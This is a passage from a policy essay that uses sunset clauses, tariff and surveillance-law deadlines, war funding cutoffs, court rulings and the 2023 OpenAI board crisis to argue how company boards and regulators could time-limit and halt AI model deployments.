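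A deadline of 72 hours is reasonable only if overseers can meet within it. South Korea's legislators knew where to go and how many of them they needed, and enough of them lived close by. A safety committee of four, like OpenAI's, could lose its majority if one member were on a long flight and another were ill, so each member needs a deputy. The committee should also have a way to meet that management doesn't control, since directors usually rely on the company's staff and accounts to call a meeting and see the documents. It should practise meeting once a year, at night and without warning, to find out which members can't be reached.

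## Making powers and permissions expire

An emergency launch that lapses after 72 hours forces a quick decision. Ordinary permissions can have an end date too, usually months or years away. An end date turns a disapproval rule into an approval rule, because insiders who want to continue then have to win a vote, rather than being free to continue unless others vote to stop them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much expiry can matter. Suppose overseers are so busy or divided that they have only a one-in-five chance of stopping a bad system in any year. Without an end date, the chance that the system is still running after three years is 0.8³, or 51%. Now suppose the permission expires every year, and the same overseers would mistakenly renew a bad system one time in five. The chance that it survives three renewals is 0.2³, or less than 1%. But good systems can lapse too. If overseers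 fail to renew a good system one time in ten, its chance of surviving all three votes is 0.9³, or 73%. Expiry is therefore most useful when a bad system would do much more harm than the loss of a good one, or when insiders can quickly get a good system restored.

An end date can apply to a law, to a power that the law gives someone, or to a single decision. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an American surveillance law, expired in June 2026. The power Congress gave presidents to reorganise government departments by a special fast procedure expired in 1984, but the departments they had already reorganised stayed as they were. One kind of import tariff has a 150-day limit, which ends the tariff but not the president's power to impose others. A company's board could similarly put an end date on its whole release policy, on management's authority to approve minor updates,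 or on permission for one model. Its rules should say whether ending a power also ends the decisions that managers made under it.

### One tariff policy under three laws

In 2025–26, President Trump pursued much the same tariff policy under three US laws with different time limits, which allows a rough comparison of these legal designs.

Trump first based his tariffs on IEEPA, the emergency law behind most American sanctions. In February 2025, after declaring emergencies mainly over illegal drugs, he announced tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over the trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10% on goods from almost every trading partner, with higher rates for many countries. No president had used this law for tariffs before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026).

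These tariffs had no end date. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs, and in February 2026 the House also voted to end it, but the tariffs stayed in effect after both votes. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025, then paused those rulings while the government appealed.

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ended the tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three. The law lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency, and the majority held that this does not include taxing them. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are an ordinary way to regulate trade. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that Congress has given presidents tariff powers explicitly and "subject to strict limits", though only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

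The government then had to give the money back. By the end of July, it had refunded about $100 billion, including interest, according to a court filing described in Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). An earlier University of Pennsylvania estimate put the possible total at $175 billion. CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs* (2026) explains that the refunds go to importers and that only some of the money has reached consumers. The reversal is incomplete even though money is one of the easier things to give back.

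Trump based his next tariffs on Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. It allows tariffs of up to 15% for serious problems with the balance of payments, meaning a country's overall payments to and from the rest of the world. These tariffs can last at most 150 days unless Congress extends them. Trump set a rate of 10% from February 24.

On May 7 the US Court of International Trade ruled two to one that these tariffs were also unlawful. ST&R's *trade court rules against section 122 tariffs* explains that the president had cited a trade deficit and several related deficits, but the majority considered none of them a balance-of-payments deficit as Congress understood the term in 1974. The court protected only the three plaintiffs, and an appeals court then put even that protection on hold, as Weaver (2026) reports in *CIT Limits Injunction in Section 122 Tariff Case*. Almost every importer kept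 paying for the 78 days between the ruling and July 24, when the 150 days ran out and the tariffs ended without anyone having to win a vote or a lawsuit.

New tariffs took effect the same day under Section 301 of the same Act, which lets the government respond to unfair foreign trade practices. Morgan Lewis' *US Administration Rebuilds Global Tariff Program Under Section 301* (2026) lists rates of 10% or 12.5%, with many exemptions, for 60 trading partners that together supply about 99.4% of American imports. The official reason was that these partners had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour.

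| | Emergency law | Section 122 | Section 301 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rates | At least 10%, and more for many countries | 10% | 10% or 12.5% |
| Required first | A declared emergency | A proclamation about international payments | An investigation, consultation and public comment |
| Time limit | None, if the president renews the emergency each year | 150 days unless Congress extends it | Four years, unless a business that benefits asks for more |
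| How they ended | Supreme Court ruling after about a year | The limit expired | Still in force |

### What the 150-day limit achieved

Trump obeyed the 150-day limit on tariffs a few months after he had avoided the 60-day limit on the Iran war. The tariff limit was harder to dispute because the tariffs' start date was clear and whether the count was still running did not depend on an undefined word like "hostilities". Any importer charged on the 151st day could also have sued for a refund. The law does not expressly forbid a president to declare a new payments problem and start another 150 days, but Trump did not try this.

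He also had a replacement ready, so he could obey the limit without giving up the policy. This is *substitution*, continuing the same policy under another legal power after the first has ended. The switch hardly shows in customs receipts. Baranovsky (2026), in *Charted*, used Treasury figures to show that receipts before refunds stayed between $21.9 billion and $25.3 billion a month from April to September, roughly three times their level before 2025. Between May and September the government paid back $134 billion in duties and collected another $119 billion.

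The limit still changed how the government made its decision. Officials opened the Section 301 investigation on March 12, just over two weeks after the temporary tariffs began. They consulted more than 45 governments, received over 1,600 public comments and heard more than 100 witnesses. The government had done none of this before imposing the emergency tariffs. A temporary permission is partly successful if it leads insiders to use a slower and more open procedure.

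It is less clear whether that procedure could have produced a different answer. The president had ordered the investigation and appointed the official who ran it, so it was unlikely to end with a recommendation against tariffs. Businesses suing over the new tariffs call the forced-labour reason a pretext for "essentially the same set of sweeping global tariffs". The near-uniform rates support them, since 60 economies are unlikely to have such similar records on forced labour. The government can reply that the lower rate mostly goes to places that ban such goods or have promised to. The trade court heard a challenge from four small businesses and 25 states on September 30 (Knauth (2026), in *US trade court to weigh challenge to Trump's forced labor tariffs*), and the case was still undecided in October.

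An AI company could do the same with a six-month trial by moving every customer, on the last day, to an "early access programme" that uses the same model. The board should therefore attach the end date to the model and its users, whatever the company calls the arrangement. A system whose permission has lapsed could return after a more demanding review, if someone other than its sponsors makes the decision.

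### The PATRIOT Act's deadlines

American surveillance laws provide a longer record of what happens when a power is due to expire. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were set to expire at the end of 2005, which reassured members who had misgivings about passing the law so quickly.

In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent. Some had caused little controversy, such as those that let criminal investigators share information with intelligence officers. Congress kept an end date for "roving" wiretaps, which follow a person from one phone to another, and for Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records with an order from a secret court. Section 215 came up for renewal ten times.

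| Deadline | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| December 2005 and February 2006 | Extended it twice, for about five weeks each time |
| March 2006 | Renewed it with some new safeguards, such as a right to challenge an order |
| December 2009, February 2010, February 2011 and May 2011 | Renewed it unchanged, the last time for four years |
| June 2015 | Let it lapse briefly, then renewed it with major changes |
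| December 2019 | Extended it for three months |
| March 2020 | Let it lapse and did not renew it |

During the four unchanged renewals, the government was using Section 215 for a programme the public knew nothing about. From 2006 the secret court let the National Security Agency collect records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers and times but not what people said. Each order expired after about 90 days, but this did little to limit the programme because the court heard only from the government and kept renewing the orders. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew of the programme but could not describe it, warned the Senate in 2011 that Americans would be stunned when they learned how officials had interpreted the law.

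Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the programme in June 2013. An independent federal privacy board later found no counterterrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The provision expired on June 1, and Senate leaders who wanted to renew it unchanged did not have the votes. The USA FREEDOM Act became law the next day. It ended bulk collection, left the records with the phone companies and let the secret court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government.

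Congress had already renewed the power several times without a public debate about the programme, so the sunset did not expose it. The sunset mattered once the programme was public, because supporters could not keep the power just by blocking a reform bill.

In 2020 the House and Senate passed different versions of a bill to renew Section 215. Trump threatened a veto, the House dropped the bill, and the section lapsed. By then the agency had already shut down its reduced phone-records programme because technical problems had led it to collect records it had no right to. Investigators could also keep using the old power in cases that had begun before the deadline. Letting the section lapse therefore had little practical effect, which made it easier for Congress to do nothing.

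### A surveillance law that expired without stopping surveillance

Section 702 is far more important to the government. Since 2008 it has let intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

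Congress renewed the law for two years in April 2024. The next deadline, April 20, 2026, produced a series of failed compromises:

- In mid-April, the House rejected a five-year renewal and an 18-month one that Trump had demanded. Congress extended the law to April 30 instead, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported.
- On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with tougher penalties for abuse (ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026)). It did not become law.
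- On April 30 Congress agreed on another short extension, which lasted until June 12.
- In June a further extension failed, with opposition in both parties.

By then the argument was only partly about surveillance. Democrats refused to extend Section 702 while Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, was about to become acting head of the intelligence agencies, and Trump wanted to link the extension to an election bill. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) describes both disputes. The law expired at the end of June 12.

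Collection continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay valid until they expire. In March, the secret court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification, which sets the rules for collection. The agencies can therefore continue until March 17, 2027, nine months after the law ended. Companies must still obey the agencies' instructions. The court settled a similar question in 2008, when an earlier surveillance law lapsed.

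Democratic staff on the House intelligence committee had warned in April that losing Section 702 would "severely damage national security" (HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026)). The Brennan Center (2026), which wants a warrant requirement, told members not to be "fearmongered" into a renewal without one, because collection would continue after the deadline. Both claims can be true, because missing the deadline didn't end the power that the staff warned against losing.

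The nine months have given Congress time to bargain without endangering anyone, and have also made it important which Congress does the bargaining. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, wants a renewal before the new members arrive in January because after that, "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden says real reform has never felt so close (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

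Supporters of a quick renewal hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members who disliked the renewal would then have to vote against the whole bill to stop it. Twenty-seven organisations objected in a letter on November 12, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). In mid-November negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include the renewal.

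If Congress does nothing, after March the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a huge change for a programme with 350,000 targets. In June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the information and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order would be another substitution, this time with less outside control than under the law it replaced.

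A company could create the same kind of delay by accident. Suppose a board's permission for a model expires in June, but the rules let existing customer contracts run to their end. Managers who expect the board to refuse renewal can sign one-year contracts in May and keep the model running until the following spring. The board should set its own limit on the wind-down, such as 30 days, and require customer contracts to comply with it.

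### How often end dates change anything

Section 702 has had eight expiry deadlines since 2008, counting the short extensions, and Section 215 has had ten. Across these 18 deadlines, Congress renewed the powers essentially unchanged 12 times, amended them four times (counting June 2015 as an amendment) and let them lapse twice.

Counting votes makes sunsets look weak because it includes 12 unchanged renewals, nine of which lasted less than four months and mostly gave Congress time to keep negotiating. There have been eight rounds of negotiation. Congress changed the law in four (2006, 2015, 2018 and 2024), renewed it unchanged in two and let it lapse in two. A researcher who counts rounds could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who counts votes.

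Renewing a law can expand the powers it grants as well as restrict them. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searching Americans' data into law, but it also widened the range of companies that the government could order to help. The FBI made 119,383 of these searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The amendments can't explain the whole drop, because searches had already fallen by about half in 2023, before the new law. The approaching sunset may have contributed, since the FBI knew it would soon have to defend its record.

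American states tried sunsets on a larger scale between 1976 and 1981, when 36 of them passed laws that would abolish certain agencies, often boards that license trades, unless the legislature renewed them. In *Sunset*, Kearney (1990) reports a survey by the campaign group Common Cause that covered about 1,500 reviews. States abolished nearly one agency in five, changed about a third and renewed slightly under half with little or no change. The effect was substantial, but a small licensing board is much easier to abolish than an intelligence programme. The reviews also took a lot of work, and by 1990 a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

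Texas kept its sunset system and gave it a permanent staff, who study each agency and publish recommendations well before the deadline. The state has abolished more than 40 agencies this way since the late 1970s. But in 2019 the legislature failed to agree on a bill to continue the state plumbing board, which was then due to close. Texas needed plumbers, and the legislature had meant to keep regulating them, but Governor Greg Abbott cancelled the sunset himself, using emergency powers from Hurricane Harvey, which had struck almost two years earlier.

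Canada's parliament let two antiterrorism powers lapse in 2007 by 159 votes to 124. One allowed police to detain people to prevent an attack, and the other let judges compel witnesses to testify. The police had hardly used either, and parliament restored both in 2013. Like the end of Section 215, this suggests overseers find it easiest to let a power lapse when little depends on it. The same is probably true of AI systems, so a first expiry date should come before many customers rely on them.

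### Objections to sunsets

Critics of sunsets often object that legislatures renew laws out of habit. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in about two days after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, and kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000. A sunset may even help a doubtful law to pass, because hesitant members can tell themselves that it won't last. *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) found that bills in the US Congress were more likely to pass if they contained a sunset clause.

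Legislators often have to act before they know enough. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) argues that a temporary law lets them see some results before committing. This is persuasive for AI, where a few months of use can reveal problems that testing missed. But overseers should set end dates only where they expect to learn something, and not on routine permissions, because a board with forty renewals on its agenda is likely to approve most of them without reading the evidence.

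Deadlines can also create a crisis. Insiders who want an unchanged renewal benefit from delay, because in the last week overseers must choose between approving everything and cutting off a service people need. Overseers can reduce this advantage by requiring insiders to submit the renewal request and its evidence 60 days before expiry. If insiders miss that date, the permission should enter a short wind-down instead of being automatically extended.

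Renewals also attract lobbyists. Kysar (2006), in *The Sun Also Rises*, argues that temporary tax breaks let legislators collect campaign contributions from the same businesses whenever a break is about to expire. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies couldn't rely on the credit when planning long projects, so it did less to encourage research. Permanent laws attract lobbyists too, but lobbyists have less reason to keep coming back.

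Section 301 shows how the drafting can make this worse. Its tariffs end after four years unless a domestic industry that benefits from them asks for them to continue. The 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods were due to end in 2022, but companies that benefited asked to keep them, and they stayed. An AI company would have a similar rule if one satisfied customer could keep a model running by writing to the board. The board should hear from customers, but it should also receive a report from an assessor who gains nothing from renewal.

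### When a deadline leads to a real review

The 2015 deadline for Section 215 led to a much better review than the 2011 one, though the power and the government's arguments for it were largely the same. By 2015 the public knew what the NSA was doing, and outsiders had examined whether it worked. The expiry date for an AI system should therefore come after overseers have a report they can use. If an outside assessor needs five months of incident records to judge a model, a permission that expires after three months will only lead to a request for more time.

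Refusing to renew must also have a real effect. The lapse of Section 702 had none for at least nine months, and the end of the Section 122 tariffs had little because other tariffs replaced them the same day. A review is more serious when both sides know that use will stop soon after a failed vote and that insiders have no easier way to get the same result.

The vote should be on the renewal alone. Congress put extensions of these surveillance powers into a defence spending bill in 2009, a general spending bill in 2019 and the annual defence bill in 2023, so members could not reject them without rejecting the rest of the bill. A board should likewise vote on renewing a model's deployment permission separately from the annual budget.

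The new permission also needs its own end date. In 2006 Congress reviewed the PATRIOT Act seriously, but it made 14 provisions permanent when they were less than five years old. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that every renewal of Section 702 has set a new end date, and that Congress has generally used these renewals to change the law. A board that has renewed a model's permission twice without finding problems could reasonably allow a longer period the third time. It should return to a shorter period when the model gains a new ability or a new group of users, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

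## Giving overseers the means to stop what has begun

When a permission expires or overseers vote to end something under way, somebody still has to make insiders comply. Legislatures can withhold money, judges can issue orders, directors can dismiss managers, and regulators can take a product off the market. Members of the public can sue, and employees can warn someone who has one of these powers.

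These methods differ in who has to prove something or win a vote, and in whether the action continues in the meantime.

| Means | Example | Result | Who has to persuade whom | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing money | Bombing of Cambodia, 1973 | Ended 45 days after the law | Overseers need a majority and the president's signature, or two-thirds | Action continues until the cut-off date |
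| Refusing new money | Iran war, 2026 | Talks on limits after nine months | Insiders need a majority | Action continues on existing money |
| Lawsuit by an injured party | Seizure of steel mills, 1952 | Ended after 55 days | Plaintiffs must persuade judges | Action usually continues |
| Dismissal by a board | OpenAI, 2023 | Reversed within five days | Directors need a majority of the board | Products stay on sale |
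| Regulator's order | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Blocked for four weeks | Regulator acts first, then the company answers | Action stops |
| Lawsuit by campaigners | Frontier AI, November 2026 | No result yet | Plaintiffs must persuade judges | Action continues |

### Cutting off the money for a war

By the spring of 1973 American troops had left Vietnam, but American aircraft were still bombing communist forces in Cambodia. On June 25 the House voted 235 to 172 to accept a Senate amendment to a spending bill (Voteview, *93rd Congress > House > Vote 192*). The amendment would have banned the use of any money, old or new, for combat in Cambodia or Laos. President Nixon vetoed the bill two days later, arguing in *Veto of the Supplemental Appropriations Bill* (1973) that the ban would "cripple or destroy" the chances of a negotiated settlement. The House failed to override the veto.

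But the government's financial year ended on June 30, and Nixon needed the rest of the money. On July 1 he signed two bills that moved the cut-off to August 15. The new ban also covered North and South Vietnam, so he could not send the bombers back there if the ceasefire failed. The bombing stopped on August 15, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia*.

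The ban was hard to evade because it applied to money from earlier laws as well as new ones, and to combat "in or over or from off the shores of" the four countries, so it covered aircraft and ships. American officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided also commit a crime, so a cut-off gives people well below the president a personal reason to stop.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* (2007) concludes that funding cutoffs have worked much better than the War Powers Resolution. The record supports this, but Congress has seldom imposed one on a president determined to continue. It kept paying for the Vietnam War while troop numbers fell from 539,000 in 1969 to 21,500 in January 1973, and the Senate voted 55 to 39 against a proposal to force a full withdrawal. A ban on ground troops in Cambodia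 became law only in January 1971, six months after the troops had left, and it didn't cover bombing.

Somalia is a weaker example than Cambodia because President Clinton had already decided to leave before the Senate voted. After 18 Americans died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, he promised to withdraw by March 31, 1994. The Senate then voted 76 to 23 to cut off funding on that date unless Congress authorised a longer stay, and the troops left on time. The cut-off probably made the promise harder to break. When managers promise to end an AI trial by a set date, a board could use the same method by cutting off the trial's computing power on that date.

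Insiders can also get around a spending limit by finding money elsewhere. In 1984 Congress banned intelligence agencies from spending money to support the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. White House staff then raised money for the contras from foreign governments and private donors, and gave them some of the proceeds from secret weapons sales to Iran. The public found out two years later. An AI company's managers could ask a business partner to pay for the computers that run a system. The board's limit should therefore apply to running the system, whoever pays for it.

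### Why refusing new money is easier

Congress has to pass a law to take back money it has already provided, and the president can veto that law, but it can refuse new money by doing nothing. Withdrawing old money therefore works like a disapproval rule with a veto, while a request for new money works like an approval rule. If 60% of the members of each house oppose a war, they are too few to override a veto but more than enough to reject a spending bill. Even the 1973 compromise treated old and new money differently. One of the bills immediately barred the use of the money it provided for combat, but left older money available until August 15.

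Even when overseers have the power to refuse, they need courage to use it. Kriner, in *Accountability Without Deliberation*, cites the failed attempt in 2007 to use war funding to force a withdrawal from Iraq. President George W. Bush vetoed a spending bill that contained a withdrawal timetable, and Congress then provided the money without one. Members feared that voters would accuse them of abandoning soldiers in the field. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress is loath to pull purse strings* describes similar accusations after South Vietnam fell in 1975, following cuts in American aid.

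Presidents can exploit this fear. In 1846 President Polk moved troops into disputed territory, where Mexican forces attacked them. According to Kriner, he then attached a declaration of war to a bill that paid for those troops, and his allies defeated an attempt to separate the two. Members of Congress could therefore vote against the war only by also voting against supplies for soldiers already under fire.

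The Iran war has become a new test of Congress's control over war funding. Congress's regular Pentagon budget did not include money for a large war, as ACLU of Maine explains. In July the House narrowly advanced a $95 billion package for the war and other priorities (Ynetnews, *House Republicans pass $95 billion Iran war budget package*, 2026), but its prospects in the Senate were uncertain. Republicans later hoped to pass up to $350 billion in military spending without Democratic votes, but Lynch's *Republicans finally surrender as their last hope flames out* relays an NBC News report that this plan had collapsed and that Democrats would not support new Pentagon money unless the war ended.

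That gave opponents something to trade. By late November, leading senators from both parties were discussing a ban on money for future offensive operations in return for tens of billions of dollars that the Pentagon said it urgently needed, according to Political Wire's *Republicans Weigh Limits On Trump's Iran War* (2026). Political Wire's *Top Republicans Eye a Deal to Restrict Iran War Funding* (2026) reported that White House officials were taking part by December 6. The need for money had led to these talks, which the June resolution had not done. But the war had already continued for nine months on existing money, and a ban on "offensive" operations might not end the blockade.

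A company's board can use computing power in much the same way. Refusing a budget to a model that already runs on the company's own machines may change little, because the model earns money from its customers. But most successful products need more machines as they grow. The board could release enough computing power for 10,000 users and require another vote before managers add more. Managers would then have to justify expanding, and if the board refused, existing users would still have a working service.

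### When judges will stop a president

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep an imminent strike from shutting them down. The companies sued, and on April 29 a judge ordered the government to return the mills. Higher courts suspended that order while they considered the case, so the government kept the mills for another month. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and he returned the mills. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

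While the case was pending, the Supreme Court also barred the government from changing steelworkers' pay or conditions unless both sides agreed. This kept the mills running without letting the government make the seizure harder to undo. Overseers who need time to judge a running AI system could similarly allow current use but forbid new customers and new features.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard guide to presidential power. Jackson described three situations:

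- A president who acts with Congress's authorisation has the most power.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances.
- A president who acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress has the least power, and can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives the president and Congress cannot take away.

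Jackson put the seizure in the last group because Congress had passed laws on labour disputes and chosen not to include a general power to seize factories.

Courts have been much less willing to stop wars. In the spring of 1973 Elizabeth Holtzman, a member of Congress, sued to end the bombing of Cambodia, and several Air Force officers joined the suit. A judge ordered a halt on July 25, but an appeals court suspended the order. Justice William Douglas reinstated it on August 4, and the other Supreme Court justices overruled him within hours. On August 8 the appeals court held that the case raised a *political question*, one that judges must leave to Congress and the president. The bombing ended a week later because Congress had cut off its funding. Opponents used both methods against the same bombing, so this is unusually direct evidence that cutting off funds can work where a lawsuit fails.

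### Who is allowed to sue

Many war powers cases fail even earlier because the plaintiff has no *standing*, the right to bring the case. In a federal court, plaintiffs need a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. The steel companies had lost control of their property, and the importers who challenged Trump's emergency tariffs had paid those tariffs. A citizen who only believes that a war is illegal has no such injury.

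Members of Congress usually lack standing too. On April 30, 1999, Representative Tom Campbell and 17 colleagues sued over the bombing of Yugoslavia during the Kosovo war. Two days earlier the House had voted 290 to 139 against ordering a withdrawal and tied 213 to 213 on supporting the air campaign. A judge dismissed the suit on June 8, two weeks after the 60-day limit passed and two days before the bombing stopped. An appeals court agreed in 2000 that the members had no standing, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October.

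The appeals court reasoned that Congress could have stopped the war by passing a law or refusing to fund it. This makes sense when most members don't want to stop the war, because a few members who lost a vote shouldn't get a second chance from a judge. It is less convincing when a majority wants to stop the war but lacks the two-thirds needed to override a veto. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) calls the courts' withdrawal from such disputes a "judicial retreat".

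In 1990 a federal judge suggested a way forward when 54 members of Congress sued to prevent an unauthorised war against Iraq. The judge rejected the argument that the whole subject was political but found the case premature because a majority of Congress had not asked for help. Congress's resolution of June 2026 on Iran came closer to providing that majority. Demand Progress' *Civil Society Groups* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 30 groups then urged Congress to authorise its own lawsuit. In *‘We Must Cut Off Funding’* (2026), Representative John Larson said he was preparing a suit and a bill to cut off funds, but a single member who sued would face the same obstacle as Campbell.

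At a discussion summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, legal experts thought that states, members of the armed forces and Congress as an institution might have arguable cases. They considered the service members' case the strongest. A soldier ordered into an illegal war faces a personal danger that a ruling could remove.

The suit filed on September 24, 2026 relies instead on Congress's constitutional power to declare war, so the plaintiffs may not have to settle how to count the 60 days. Hurowitz reports that NIAC Action, a group that campaigns for diplomacy with Iran, brought it on behalf of Iranian Americans and asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional. Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026) reports that in early December NIAC and eight Iranians who had lost relatives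 in the war asked a federal court for the same kind of ruling. The court has not yet decided, and the war continues.

A death in the family is a much more concrete injury than disagreement with a policy, but declaring the war illegal would not remedy a past death, so the plaintiffs will probably need to show they are still in danger. Families can more easily sue for compensation, as relatives of two Trinidadian men killed in an American boat strike in October 2025 have done in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). If they win, the government may have to pay them, but it wouldn't have to stop the strikes.

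If a court reaches the main question, Jackson's categories will help the plaintiffs. Congress directed the president to withdraw on June 23, and NIAC (2026) notes that American forces returned to the fighting on July 7. Even if a concurrent resolution has no legal force of its own, it is good evidence of what Congress wanted. The government can reply that the president commands the armed forces and that Congress later rejected similar resolutions.

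People worried about an AI launch would have a similar problem with standing, because most of them have not yet suffered harm. A company could solve part of this problem in advance by giving its safety committee a contractual right to ask a court for an order stopping the launch. The committee would still have to prove that managers broke the agreement. It should ask the judge for an interim order, since the launch would otherwise go ahead while the case continued. Interim orders usually require a risk of harm that money can't repair, which would be fairly easy to show if managers were about to publish a model's weights.

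### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

A board can dismiss a chief executive without a judge's permission. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 but could not make the decision last.

- **Friday, November 17.** Four of the six directors remove Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with them. Mira Murati becomes interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, whom the board has removed as its chair, resigns from the company.
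- **Sunday, November 19.** Talks about Altman's return fail. The board appoints Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as the new interim chief executive.
- **Monday, November 20.** Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees sign a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigns. One of the signatories is Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman.
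- **Tuesday, November 21.** OpenAI agrees to bring Altman back. Only one of the four directors who removed him, Adam D'Angelo, keeps a seat.

The directors could legally remove Altman without proving misconduct. They controlled a nonprofit, so investors could not vote them out. But employees could leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the directors had refused to give way, they might have kept control of the company but lost nearly all its staff.

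The board made this worse by giving few reasons. It told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement, and Shear reportedly struggled to get a full explanation. Employees therefore had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't assess. Directors sometimes have good reasons to stay quiet, such as protecting a source, but they should prepare an explanation they can give staff and partners on the first day.

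The episode is limited evidence about stopping a dangerous product. A review by the law firm WilmerHale, commissioned by the new board, found that the directors had acted within their authority. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's products stayed on sale throughout. Staff might have accepted a three-week delay to a model much more readily than the loss of their chief executive. They did not stage a comparable revolt when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, although managers had made that decision themselves.

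A board should have a less drastic option than dismissal. It could order engineers to switch off a single system, and tell staff in advance that such an order is binding and won't threaten their jobs or shares.

### Who can halt a release now

Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California, the company's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so the committee doesn't have to prove that managers broke a rule. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, which gives him some distance from management. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors.

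A committee that halts a model before launch keeps it from customers while the argument continues. The agreement refers to halting a "release", so it is less clear whether the committee can halt a model that customers already use. The committee should get this settled in writing, and should know which engineer would carry out its order and what the engineer should do if the chief executive objects.

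Anthropic's arrangement is less direct. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, who can order managers to stop. If the directors refuse, the trust can try to replace them, but the model stays on sale until a new majority votes to withdraw it. Neither the trustees nor the directors need to prove that a model is dangerous. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the company's October filing to sell shares to the public bars trustees from directly holding its stock.

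Under the filing, one special share also carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except those board seats. The seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own and can give away most of their wealth without losing the vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to launch something quickly or stop it from launching something. Because some of the founders run Anthropic, insiders hold most of the votes on matters outside the trust's control.

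The trust's power to choose directors has no end date, but the company can amend that power. A trust is a much weaker check if the people it restrains can change its powers during a dispute. Anthropic could reduce this danger by requiring the trustees' consent to any amendment and a delay of several months before it takes effect.

The trust has never had a public confrontation like OpenAI's, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff would side with directors who removed a founder.

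### Regulators with the power to block a model

A regulator has already taken a major AI service offline. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a temporary order against ChatGPT over its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users the same day. It restored access on April 28, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check.

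The authority did not have to prove its case in court first, so OpenAI had to satisfy it while the service was down. The block also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, partly, it seems, because people found ways around the block. Such an order can quickly force a company to make a specific repair, but it is much less effective at keeping determined users away from a system.

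The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Under the AI Act, it can also ask a company to withdraw or recall a model.

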